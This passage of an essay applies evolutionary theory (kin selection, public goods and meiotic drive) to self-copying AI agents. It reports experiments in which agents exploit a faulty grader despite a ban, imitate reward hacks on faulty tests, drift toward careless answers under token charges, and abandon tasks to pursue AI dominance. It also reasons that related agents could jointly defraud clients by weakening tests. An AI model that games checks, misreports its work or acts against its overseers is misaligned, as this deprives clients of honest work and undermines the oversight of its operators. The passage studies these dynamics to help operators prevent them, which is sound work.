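High relatedness also doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated hunters could catch hares alone or stags together, and each was always paired with an exact copy of itself. Of the 30 populations that started out hunting only hares, just four evolved to cooperate. A relatedness of 1 removes the advantage of exploiting a partner, but cooperative behaviour still has to arise in some variant.

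### When relatives compete for the same places

Since relatedness restrains greed, an operator might try to keep relatives together, for instance by starting each new copy on its parent's server. Biologists used to expect helping to evolve more easily in animals that stay near their birthplace, because they live among relatives and even indiscriminate helping should tend to benefit kin. But these animals also compete with their relatives for space, and Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that the two effects can cancel exactly.

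In Taylor's model, a population lives on many patches with $N$ breeding places each. An act of help costs the helper $c$ offspring and gives the patch $b$ offspring in total, some of them the helper's own. A share $s$ of all offspring stay on the patch (this $s$ has nothing to do with Frank's), and the rest move far away. The offspring on each patch then compete for its $N$ places. If $R$ is the helper's average relatedness to offspring born on its patch, the net effect on its variant is

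$$-c + bR - s^2(b-c)R$$

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third is the loss from crowding. Of the $b-c$ extra offspring, a share $s$ stay on the patch and take places from others. A share $s$ of those others were also born there, so their average relatedness is also $R$.

Relatedness itself depends on how many offspring stay. Two offspring on a patch have the same mother with probability $1/N$. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born there, which happens with probability $s^2$. This gives

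$$R = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s^2R$$

If we solve for $R$ and substitute it into the net effect, $s$ cancels, and helping spreads only if $b/N > c$. Since $b/N$ is the helper's own share of the benefit, the helper has to gain from the act itself, just as it would among strangers.

When each patch has four places and 90% of offspring stay, relatedness is 0.64. Hamilton's rule without the crowding term suggests that helping will spread once the benefit exceeds 1.6 times the cost. Crowding raises the threshold to four times the cost, the same as if every offspring left.

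*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) simplifies this by measuring relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. Hamilton's rule then still gives the right answer. On a full server with room for 100 agents, each extra copy displaces another agent. If a helper is as closely related to the displaced agents as to those it helps, relatedness gives its variant no advantage.

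Whitlock (2011) argues that the exact cancellation requires restrictive conditions, and Taylor noted that it fails if individuals help each other just before they disperse. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) models individuals that can leave crowded patches more readily than uncrowded ones. Selection favoured doing so, and the extra offspring then moved away instead of displacing relatives. Without that local competition, staying near relatives promoted helping.

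Agents that can rent another server when theirs is full resemble these dispersers, while agents confined to one machine with a fixed number of slots are closer to Taylor's model. Limiting how far a lineage can spread is a good reason to confine agents, but operators who do so shouldn't also count on the agents to be considerate toward their copies.

In Frank's model, a fixed budget favors greedier variants even more strongly. If each team receives the same amount of compute each month whatever it produces, the factor $1-y$ disappears and fitness is $x/y$. Restraint no longer makes the pool larger, so greedier variants spread at any relatedness below 1.

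### Three ways to pay a team

So far, each agent has received whatever it could take. This happens when agents order copies of themselves using a shared wallet. It also happens when several agents work together and an operator pays each one for the results it claims, such as tickets closed. The level of grabbing then settles at $1-r$, and the agents that take from their teammates profit most.

An operator could instead divide the team's earnings equally. Each agent's fitness is then $1-y$, the average output. Grabbing more changes a variant's fitness by $-r$ per unit, which is always a loss because $r$ is at least $1/N$. Agents therefore stop grabbing even in a team of strangers. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, regards this as the second major way evolution has produced cooperation, alongside relatedness. When members can't compete with each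 other, they can do better only by making the group more productive. Someone has to enforce the split, and Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, extended the model to groups whose members use their own resources to enforce it.

But an equal split still rewards shirking. Suppose an agent can spend $c$ dollars on extra computing that increases the team's earnings by $b$. Its variant gets back only $rb$, so the extra spending spreads only if $rb > c$. In a team of four strangers, $r$ is 1/4, so each dollar spent must earn the team more than four dollars. If a check costs one dollar and earns the team three, an agent that skips it saves a dollar and loses 75 cents. As Frank (2010) puts it in *A general model of the public goods dilemma*, selection favours contributions to a common good only when some benefit to the contributor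 offsets the cost. This problem largely disappears if the operator pays for everyone's computing, because an agent then saves nothing by doing less.

Experiments with robots show that selection can favour agents that neglect shared work when private work is also available. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, ten robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for each of the ten. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots cooperated on the large ones. A robot gained one point from either kind of token, but it needed a partner to push a large one, and robots that did nothing gained the same point.

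The operator can go further and copy only whole teams. Earnings go into an account that no member can draw on, and when the balance is high enough, a script copies each member once. Every member then leaves the same number of copies, so a shirker gains nothing over its teammates and slows the copying of its own team. If the joint account also pays for computing, extra effort is worthwhile for the team whenever $b > c$, compared with $b > 4c$ for four strangers under an equal split.

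*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes selection in organisations that use AI agents as the sum of selection between groups and selection within them. Copying whole teams sets the within-group part to zero for the agents, provided that no member can order copies of itself in the meantime and that all members are copied equally often. An agent that could get itself copied twice when its teammates are copied once would bring back selection within the team.

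Copying whole teams also has practical drawbacks. Selection depends on differences between teams, so an operator with three teams learns little from comparing them. If an excellent team includes a lazy agent, the script will copy that agent too, because it copies only whole teams.

None of these payment rules protects clients or other teams. The $1-y$ in the model stands for useful output, but an operator pays for measured output. Suppose an agent in a team of ten spends $20 on weakening a client's tests, and the team's pay goes up by $100. Under an equal split among strangers, the agent gets only $10 back, less than it spent. In a team of exact copies, its variant gets the whole $100. Hamilton's rule applies to fraud on behalf of the team as well as to honest help, so the high relatedness that stops agents from stealing from each other also gives them more reason to defraud the client together.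 If the operator copies whole teams, the fraudulent team also multiplies faster than honest ones, and a member that reported the fraud would reduce its own team's chances of being copied.

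## Experiments with copying programs and language-model agents

Theory can show that a trick that yields 1.2 copies per round will spread, but experiments are needed to find out whether such tricks arise and how many copies they yield. A direct experiment needs a population in which earnings determine which agents are copied. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built such a population in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using 20 language-model agents that answer arithmetic questions for money.

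### Selection on prompts in a simulated market

All 20 agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same question, such as "What is (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)?", and earned 100 units for answering, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

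One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fines but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. Nobody told the agents about the payment rule or the risk of bankruptcy, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, along with a neutral version that had no money in it:

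| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection was harsh in both markets. At the starting averages, an agent lost 215 units per round in the market where errors cost money and 209 in the market where tokens did, so it went bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the error market or fewer than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent in the token market was still losing money at the end, which suggests that selection was not yet complete.

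The token market did not penalise wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed. The model usually gets long multiplications right when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call such traits correlated, because selection on one also changes the other. The surviving prompts in the token market had lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

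The neutral version controls for bias in the rewriting model, which could raise accuracy without selection if it tends to make any prompt more careful. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. With only ten runs this could be chance (p = 0.12), but rewriting alone could also have produced about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. The gap between that market's final accuracy of 94% and the neutral version's 67% is a better measure of selection's effect there. In the token market, selection apparently more than offset the effect of rewriting, leaving accuracy 57 points below the neutral level. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the market with fines.

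The same issue will come up whenever a parent agent writes its child's prompt, as in Conway Research's Automaton. Unlike DNA mutations, an agent's edits may be biased towards what the agent considers good practice. This bias could protect people when selection for careless work is weak, but it did not protect them here, where selection was strong.

In eight of the ten token market runs, every agent alive in the last round descended from a single founder, and across all ten the leading lineage made up 93% of the population on average. In the neutral runs, the leading lineage averaged 32%, and an average of nearly seven founders still had descendants. Luck alone can therefore eliminate most lineages within 25 rounds, but the loss of all but one is a sign of selection.

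The silent calculators multiplied while giving mostly wrong answers, which deprived their clients of a benefit but took nothing from other agents. Because the agents never met, traded or drew on a common budget, the experiment shows selection for an unwanted trait but can't show whether selection favours agents that exploit other agents. It is also unusual for a market to keep paying for wrong answers, although Pilgrim and colleagues point out that nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work.

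Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors, but such a market might have done better. By the last round, the careful agents used 283 more tokens per question than the silent agents and were right 84 percentage points more often. With both charges, the careful agents would come out ahead once the fine exceeded 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough if the market checked every answer, but if it checked only half of them, the expected fine would be 250 and the silent agents would win again.

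### Programs that can steal energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied a population of 16,384 agents that can rob one another. Each agent is a tiny program that starts as 32 random bytes, which the computer runs as instructions for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. Nobody writes a self-copying program, but some strings of bytes happen to copy themselves, and these spread.

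In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and a random partner. The simulation joins the two into a 64-byte loop that both can read and overwrite. Each instruction uses one unit, and programs with more energy run faster, so a program with three quarters of the pair's energy executes about three quarters of the instructions. To reproduce, a program has to overwrite its partner's bytes with its own. The simulation then cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population.

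The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which drains energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Suppose copying takes 11 instructions and a thief drains 16 units. A program's energy then changes as follows:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains by stealing whether or not its partner steals, but two programs that steal end up with less than two honest ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Random pairing makes relatedness zero, so Hamilton's rule predicts that stealing will take over.

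In most of the experiments, stealing persisted but did not take over. It settled at a low level in the main runs, including those where programs could evolve how much to take. To check that constant mutation wasn't just breaking the thieves' code, Jha and colleagues turned mutation off and seeded a random population with a few copying programs and a few STEAL instructions. Thieves stayed below 20%. The researchers then made stealing easier to evolve by shortening it to one byte, and varied how much each theft took and how much it wasted. On average, thieves made up between 7.5% and 31% of the population, depending on the amount taken.

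Jha and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that thieves starve. If a thief steals $\delta$ units with each of the $L$ instructions it needs for copying, and keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of what it takes, the pair loses $1 + (1-\alpha)\delta$ units per instruction. The pair starts with $2\epsilon$ units, where $\epsilon$ is the energy that each program receives. The energy therefore runs out before the thief has finished copying itself if

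$$2\epsilon < L\,\bigl(1 + (1-\alpha)\,\delta\bigr)$$

With the figures above, this happens when $\delta$ is greater than about 17. Some of the results fit the formula. In the test without mutation, thieves did much worse when each theft took 32 units instead of 16. But the formula also implies that the size of theft at which thieves starve depends heavily on how much they waste. Thieves that keep 25% of what they take should starve when each theft takes about 4.5 units, while those that keep 95% should starve only at about 67. In the experiments, the share of thieves was around 20% in both cases, so Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy can't be the whole explanation.

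Another explanation is that honest programs carry unspent energy from round to round. Programs can use energy to run faster, so an honest program with a lot of saved energy can overwrite a thief before the thief has finished. This happened in one recorded run.

The last explanation concerns timing, and it matters most for AI agents. Jha and colleagues built a simpler model in which agents always cooperate or always defect, and agents with more energy are more likely to copy themselves over their partners. Cheating a cooperator brings 3.5 units, where cooperating would have brought 2, while two defectors lose half a unit each. The researchers kept these payoffs fixed and changed only the order of events:

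| Order of events | Which type takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, compare energy, copy | Defectors |
| Compare energy, interact, copy | Cooperators |
| Compare energy, copy, interact | Cooperators |

Defectors win if they can use what they have just taken to get copied. If the comparison that decides who is copied comes before the theft, the theft happens too late to affect it. If copying comes first, each agent interacts with a copy of itself, so defectors meet only defectors. When Jha and colleagues let the order evolve as well, cooperators took over unless two defectors could profit from each other, and even then cooperators kept a substantial share.

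A script that copies an agent as soon as its balance passes $150 follows the first order, so money stolen in the morning can pay for a copy that afternoon. An operator could move towards the second order by deciding which agents to copy before a round of trading begins. It is unclear how well this would work, because in the model the winner of each encounter replaces the loser, whereas an agent in a market could keep stolen money until the next decision.

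The result is also fragile in other ways. In a variant described in an appendix, the program with more energy always ran first, programs could also share energy, and those above a certain level received no more free energy. With thefts fixed at 16 units, a large part of the population stole. Taking the energy for each instruction from the memory it touched, instead of from the program that ran it, made sharing dominate. An operator deciding how to bill for compute might not expect the decision to have such an effect.

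"Cooperation" in these experiments also means little more than not stealing, since an honest program still reproduces by erasing its partner. A version in which programs could earn energy by solving sums gives somewhat better evidence of joint work. If both partners solved a joint problem, each received 6 shares of energy. If both worked alone, each received 5. If one worked alone while its partner solved the joint problem, it received 7 and the partner received 2. The programs converged on the joint problem, and they solved it more often on a grid, where they interacted only with neighbours, than with random partners. When some places received much more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simple programs with little energy, while populations on the grid kept more complex ones.

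### Simulations without inheritance

Some other simulations can look evolutionary because agents run out of resources or reproduce, even if the population cannot evolve. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five agents an energy budget that they used by generating tokens and refilled by answering exam questions. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some. The researchers did not copy successful agents, so nothing was inherited and the population could not evolve.

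Such a study can still show how often agents defect before selection has acted on them. Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a job, so that any agent that attempted it would earn nothing. Only one of the five agents did this, four times in all, and only when instructed to maximise its own energy. That is reassuring if the population never changes, but less so when agents are rewarded with the means to copy themselves, because a rare habit can soon become common if it helps agents reproduce and their copies inherit it.

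*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) simulates agents that move around a grid collecting energy. They can spend 150 units to produce an offspring, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. But all agents in an experiment have the same system prompt, and the paper describes nothing that would make an offspring resemble its parent more than it resembles other agents. Killing could therefore give an agent the energy for more offspring without making the next generation any more likely to kill.

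The models differed in how they treated other agents. When Masumori and Ikegami put two agents with little energy in a world without food, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, and all of these models are now old. Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. If the researchers had put both models in one world and let offspring run on their parents' model, the difference would have been heritable, and selection could have acted on it. A farming game in which reproducing agents also enforce norms comes closer to such an experiment.

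### Descent and imitation

In the arithmetic market, a habit could become common only if agents with the habit left more copies of themselves. Agents that can see each other's work can also imitate each other, so a habit can spread outside the lineage where it arose, even if no agents are added or removed.

Google DeepMind set a group of 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The instructions forbade cheating. In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Nine agents used the exploit readily, and five more hesitated but joined in after seeing cheats overtake them. Another 24 refused to use it. These 24 filed reports and posted warnings, but nobody was reading the reports, and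 they had no way to remove false proofs. The remaining 62 never noticed the exploit, so 14 of the 38 agents that knew about it used it.

These agents competed for credit, which they could not use to copy themselves. If each solved problem had earned one copy, and the cheats had solved all of the last 34, the 14 cheats would have made at least 2.4 new copies each on average, and the other 86 agents at most 0.43. Imitation had already increased the number of cheats from one to 14, and self-copying would have increased it further.

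Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined imitation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Under the rules, agents could not use special tricks to pass the test and had to report any problem they could not complete as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

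Vaid then tested how much the spread of cheating depends on the cheat being accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to learn from an accepted cheat both how to pass the test and that nobody objects, and a rejection seems to remove only the second lesson. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these figures measure how readily cheating spreads rather than how often it starts. Cheating also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

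Agents imitated a cheat even when few of them could see its work. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Nothing marked the submissions as accepted or rejected. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share of agents cheating to 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

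One of these experiments tested whether the habit of cheating lasted, which makes it the most informative for a population that reproduces. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the habit. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

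Whether a habit learned by imitation then passes to an agent's copies depends on what those copies inherit. A copy that starts from its parent's full conversation would probably cheat too, but one that starts from a short memory file might not, unless the file describes the trick. An operator can test this by starting a new agent from the suspected cheater's files in a workspace that contains no other agent's work. If the new agent still cheats more than one started from the original files, copies can inherit the habit through the suspected cheater's files.

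### Copying whoever earns more

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users with AI assistants that play games about shared resources. Each user chooses a language model and tells it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The model writes a strategy and turns it into code. After each set of games, every user looks at one other user's earnings and is more likely to copy that user's model and instruction the higher those earnings are.

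No assistant reproduces, but the arithmetic is nearly that of the replicator equation. Willis and colleagues set the probability of copying at $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the share of selfish assistants. If they earn $\Delta$ more than the rest, and luck evens out, their share changes in each round by

$$p\,(1-p)\,\tanh(\Delta/2)$$

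The expression for copying by descent is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is here the difference in growth rates. For small differences, imitation therefore works like selection at half speed. Even if an operator forbade agents to copy themselves, selfish agents would still spread if customers kept switching to whatever earned their neighbours the most.

In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone earned less. Each contributor's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, just as it does in large teams of strangers. In one game, a common fund doubles whatever players put in and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 for each unit contributed in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

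### How a costly habit can spread

When users copy high earners, a habit spreads only if it increases earnings. The agents in Vaid's experiments also imitated rejected cheats, so they can imitate behavior that earned nothing. A habit can therefore spread even if it makes the agents that have it leave fewer copies.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, deliberately created such habits. They had a language model write and rewrite prompts that would make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on, keeping the versions that spread best. This process selected for ideas that spread, regardless of their effect on the agents. The researchers then gave one of these prompts to one agent in a team of six assigned to write software. In one run, an agent devoted to whales sent its teammates messages about whale culture. The others took up the subject, started a project on whale sounds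 and recorded it in their memory files. In another run, agents abandoned their task to work for AI dominance over humans.

Agents that drop their paid work to talk about whales would earn less, so under a reproductive reward they would leave fewer copies. Whether the idea dies out with them depends on how fast it finds new carriers. Suppose the idea costs its carriers a fraction $c$ of their copies, and each carrier wins over $m$ other agents per round while the idea is rare. If copies inherit the idea and other agents leave one copy each, the number of carriers grows when

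$$(1-c)(1+m) > 1$$

With $m = 0$, the idea spreads only by descent and any cost eliminates it. But suppose carriers leave 0.8 copies per round and each wins over half an agent. Ten carriers become 15, and these leave 12 copies, so the idea multiplies by 1.2 per round. A cheat that leaves 1.2 copies and has no imitators spreads equally fast. As the idea becomes common, carriers find fewer agents left to win over, but this does not save the others:

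| Round | Carriers | Other agents | Carriers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 5 | 19 | 61 | 24% |
| 10 | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| 15 | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 7 | 0 | 98% |

Agents without the idea leave more copies in every round, but they still disappear because they or their descendants keep adopting it. The population shrinks from 100 agents to about seven. The idea spreads because of its effect on the agents that hear it, even though their lineages would do best if they ignored it.

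The experiments suggest that $m$ is often small. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did not take up the idea of AI dominance. Ideas rarely spread through the whole team when the first carrier could talk to only one other agent. A short warning in the prompt about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Habits can also fade, as the cheating in Vaid's networks did when the problem changed. If half of the carriers in the example dropped the idea each round, the number of carriers would be multiplied by 0.6 each round instead of 1.2, and the idea would die out.

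A cheat that helps its carriers copy themselves has no such disadvantage to overcome. If each carrier leaves 1.2 copies per round and each copy attracts half an imitator on average, the number of carriers multiplies by 1.8 per round. Imitation also gets around some of the safeguards against cheats spreading by descent. Copying whole teams removes the advantage of leaving more copies than one's teammates, but a teammate's trick can still be worth imitating if it earns the team money. Records of descent let an inspector trace a cheating agent's offspring, but they don't show which unrelated agents read its work. An operator who finds a cheat would therefore need to know which agents had seen it as well as which had inherited it. Deleting the cheat from the shared record might prevent further imitation, but Vaid did not test this.

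## Meiotic drive and cheating in the copying process

The defectors described so far gained copies by ending up with more money, energy or credit than their rivals. A variant can also gain copies by interfering with the copying process. If a script copies every agent whose balance passes $150, an agent that gets the script to copy it twice will spread without earning more money. Some genes cheat in this way when animals and plants reproduce. Biologists call this meiotic drive, and they have worked out how much such a gene can harm its carriers and still spread.

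### An even chance for each gene copy

An animal inherits one set of genes from its mother and one from its father, so it has two copies of almost every gene. The copies may differ, as when one would give a fly red eyes and the other white. Each sperm or egg receives only one copy. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally gives both copies the same chance, so if a mouse has ten pups, each copy reaches about five. This is Mendel's first law. Veller (2022) reports in *Mendel's First Law* that it holds for most genes in most of the sexual species biologists have checked.

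Because an ordinary gene has an even chance of reaching each offspring, then luck aside, it can become more common only if the animals that carry it have more offspring. A driver is a gene that reaches more than half of its carrier's offspring, so it can spread without helping its carrier, and even while harming it.

Drivers work differently in females and males. Meiosis in a female produces one egg and some small cells, called polar bodies, that never become offspring. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, a gene that improves its odds of ending up in the egg will become more common. In males, drivers usually disable the sperm that carry the other gene copy, so the male can lose up to half of his sperm.

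### The condition for a rare driver to spread

In a population of constant size, each animal leaves two offspring on average. An ordinary gene copy is inherited by half of them, so it leaves one copy of itself.

Now suppose that a driver reaches a share $k$ of its carrier's offspring, and that carrying it reduces the number of offspring by a fraction $t$. While the driver is rare, hardly any animal inherits it from both parents, so nearly every carrier has one driver and one ordinary copy. Such a carrier has $2(1-t)$ offspring, of which a share $k$ inherit the driver. The driver spreads if it leaves more than one copy of itself:

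$$2k(1-t) > 1$$

Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, credit this result to a classic model by the biologist Egbert Leigh. Solving it for $t$ gives the largest cost that a driver can impose and still spread, which is $1 - 1/(2k)$:

| Share of offspring that inherit the driver | Driver spreads if its cost is below |
|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 0% |
| 55% | 9% |
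| 75% | 33% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

At $k = 0.95$, a driver that reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 40% still leaves 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 copies of itself per generation, so it spreads almost as fast as the cheats that left 1.2.

Many drivers work in only one sex, which halves their advantage. If males pass a driver to 95% of their offspring and females to 50%, the average is 72.5%. The driver can then spread only if it reduces its carriers' fitness by less than about 31%, assuming the reduction applies to both sexes.

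### Taking over or stopping partway

As a driver becomes common, more animals inherit it from both parents. It gains nothing from driving in these animals because they carry no rival copy, but it may do extra damage. Let $s$ be the fraction of its offspring that an animal with two copies loses.

To see whether the driver takes over completely, consider the last few ordinary copies in a population where nearly every animal has two drivers. An ordinary copy is in an animal that has lost only a fraction $t$ of its offspring, but it reaches just $1-k$ of them. The animals around it have lost a fraction $s$. The ordinary copies therefore disappear if

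$$2(1-k)(1-t) < 1-s$$

If the left side is larger, ordinary copies recover whenever they become rare. A driver that can invade then stops at an intermediate frequency, which Madgwick and Wolf's formula gives as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{2k(1-t)-1}{s-2t}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the driver's share of all copies of the gene. For a driver that reaches 75% of offspring, the possible outcomes include:

| Offspring lost with one copy | Offspring lost with two copies | Driver's final share | Average loss in the population |
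|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 0% | 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

A driver that reduces the offspring of animals with two copies by 40% harms the population more than one that kills all such animals. Those deaths keep removing the deadlier driver from the population, while the milder one spreads until every animal has two copies and 40% fewer offspring.

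A driver can stop spreading partway through a population only if two copies are much more harmful than one. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* uses a model with the same invasion condition, in which a driver that can invade always takes over. The equations predict this when two copies are no more harmful than one.

*Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* explores how a real driver, an abnormal chromosome, spreads when it reduces plants' fitness by different amounts. The chromosome reaches about 70% to 83% of a plant's offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). When the driver reduced the fitness of only plants with two copies, it always invaded but took over in only about 1.5% of cases. When the model drew all the fitness reductions at random, including those for plants with one copy, the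 driver could invade in only about 6% of cases, despite biasing reproduction in its favor.

A successful driver can also destroy its population. Some drivers are on the X chromosome and disable sperm that carry a Y, so affected males father only daughters. If every X chromosome carried such a driver, there would soon be no males. One of these drivers, found in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, can make laboratory populations go extinct. In the wild, its frequency never exceeds about 30%, and its geographical pattern has stayed the same for some 80 years. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) considers several explanations for this stability without settling on one.

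### Three drivers in mice and flies

R2d2, a stretch of DNA on mouse chromosome 2, shows how fast a takeover can be. It varies in length, and long versions can reach 95% of a female's offspring. *R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) tracks it in several laboratory populations. In one of them, the long version rose from 50% to 85% of gene copies in ten generations and reached 100% by the fifteenth. In simulations without drive, a takeover by luck took a median of 184 generations.

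Females with one long copy of R2d2 had average litters of 6.5 pups when it was driving, compared with 8.1 for other females, a reduction of 19%. Since males pass on both versions of R2d2 equally often, driving increases the long version's share only if $2k \times 0.81$ exceeds 1, which means at least 62% of a mother's pups must inherit it. The long version exceeded that threshold, and mothers in which it was driving passed on more copies per litter than mothers in which it was not, despite their smaller litters. Females with two long copies had normal litters of 8.1, so low fertility in these females would not stop the long version from taking over. Among wild mice, however, it makes up only about 14% of copies. Didion and colleagues found this surprising, though they knew that other genes influence how strongly R2d2 drives.

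In a second colony, set up to preserve the genetic variety of eight founding strains, the long version rose from 18% to 62% in 13 generations. DNA near a driver tends to be inherited with it, so the driver's spread threatened to eliminate variety across a large part of chromosome 2. According to *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21*, the breeders used genetic markers to choose parents and removed the driver in five generations, but lost some of the neighbouring DNA with it.

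The mouse t haplotype, by contrast, has stopped spreading partway through the population. It is a large block of genes on chromosome 17 that are inherited together. Male carriers pass it to 90–100% of their offspring, and female carriers to the usual half. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* puts its age at 1.5 to 2 million years. Most versions kill any embryo that inherits the same version from both parents. If both parents carry the same version, and the father passes it on 95% of the time and the mother 50%, then 47.5% of their embryos should die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found a similar loss, with litters 40% smaller when both parents were carriers.

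These deaths explain why the t haplotype doesn't take over, but not why it is as rare as it is. If males pass it on with probability $k$, and every embryo with two copies dies, the share of adult mice that carry it should settle at

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} - 1}$$

Even at $k = 0.9$, this is two thirds. The review by Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues puts the actual figure between 0% and about 30%, depending on the population, so the simple model must leave out other disadvantages of carrying the driver. One may arise when females mate with more than one male, because a carrier's sperm then have to compete with another male's, and the driver has damaged half of the carrier's.

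Biologists found the best-known driver in fruit flies by accident. The geneticist Yuichiro Hiraizumi was crossing males that had a gene for red eyes on one chromosome and a gene for white eyes on the other. Half of the offspring should have had white eyes, but a few of the crosses produced only red-eyed flies, according to American Scientist. The red-eye gene was on the same chromosome as a driver, now called Segregation Distorter, or SD. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) still use a visible marker to measure drive in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*. In their crosses, all of a carrier male's offspring inherited the SD chromosome when no other gene interfered.

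Despite this advantage, SD makes up only 1–5% of the relevant chromosomes in most populations. Many males with two copies are sterile, males with one copy produce fewer sperm, and harmful mutations have built up near the driver. Many flies also carry suppressors, genes that stop SD from biasing reproduction.

SD chromosomes can compete with one another while their total frequency stays low and steady. Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*, tested 452 lines of African flies and found 12 SD chromosomes. Ten were of a single type that males passed to all their offspring, and their DNA was so similar that this type must have spread across the continent very recently. The other two drove weakly or not at all. SD's total frequency stayed at about 2% while the strong driver was replacing weak ones.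 An operator who tracks only the total share of cheating agents could likewise miss stronger cheaters replacing weaker ones.

### How common drive is

Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues argue in their review that drive is much more widespread than biologists thought when they regarded drivers as curiosities, since researchers have found it in nearly every major group they have studied closely, including plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. This is consistent with Veller's point that most genes obey Mendel's law, because a species can have a few drivers among thousands of fair genes.

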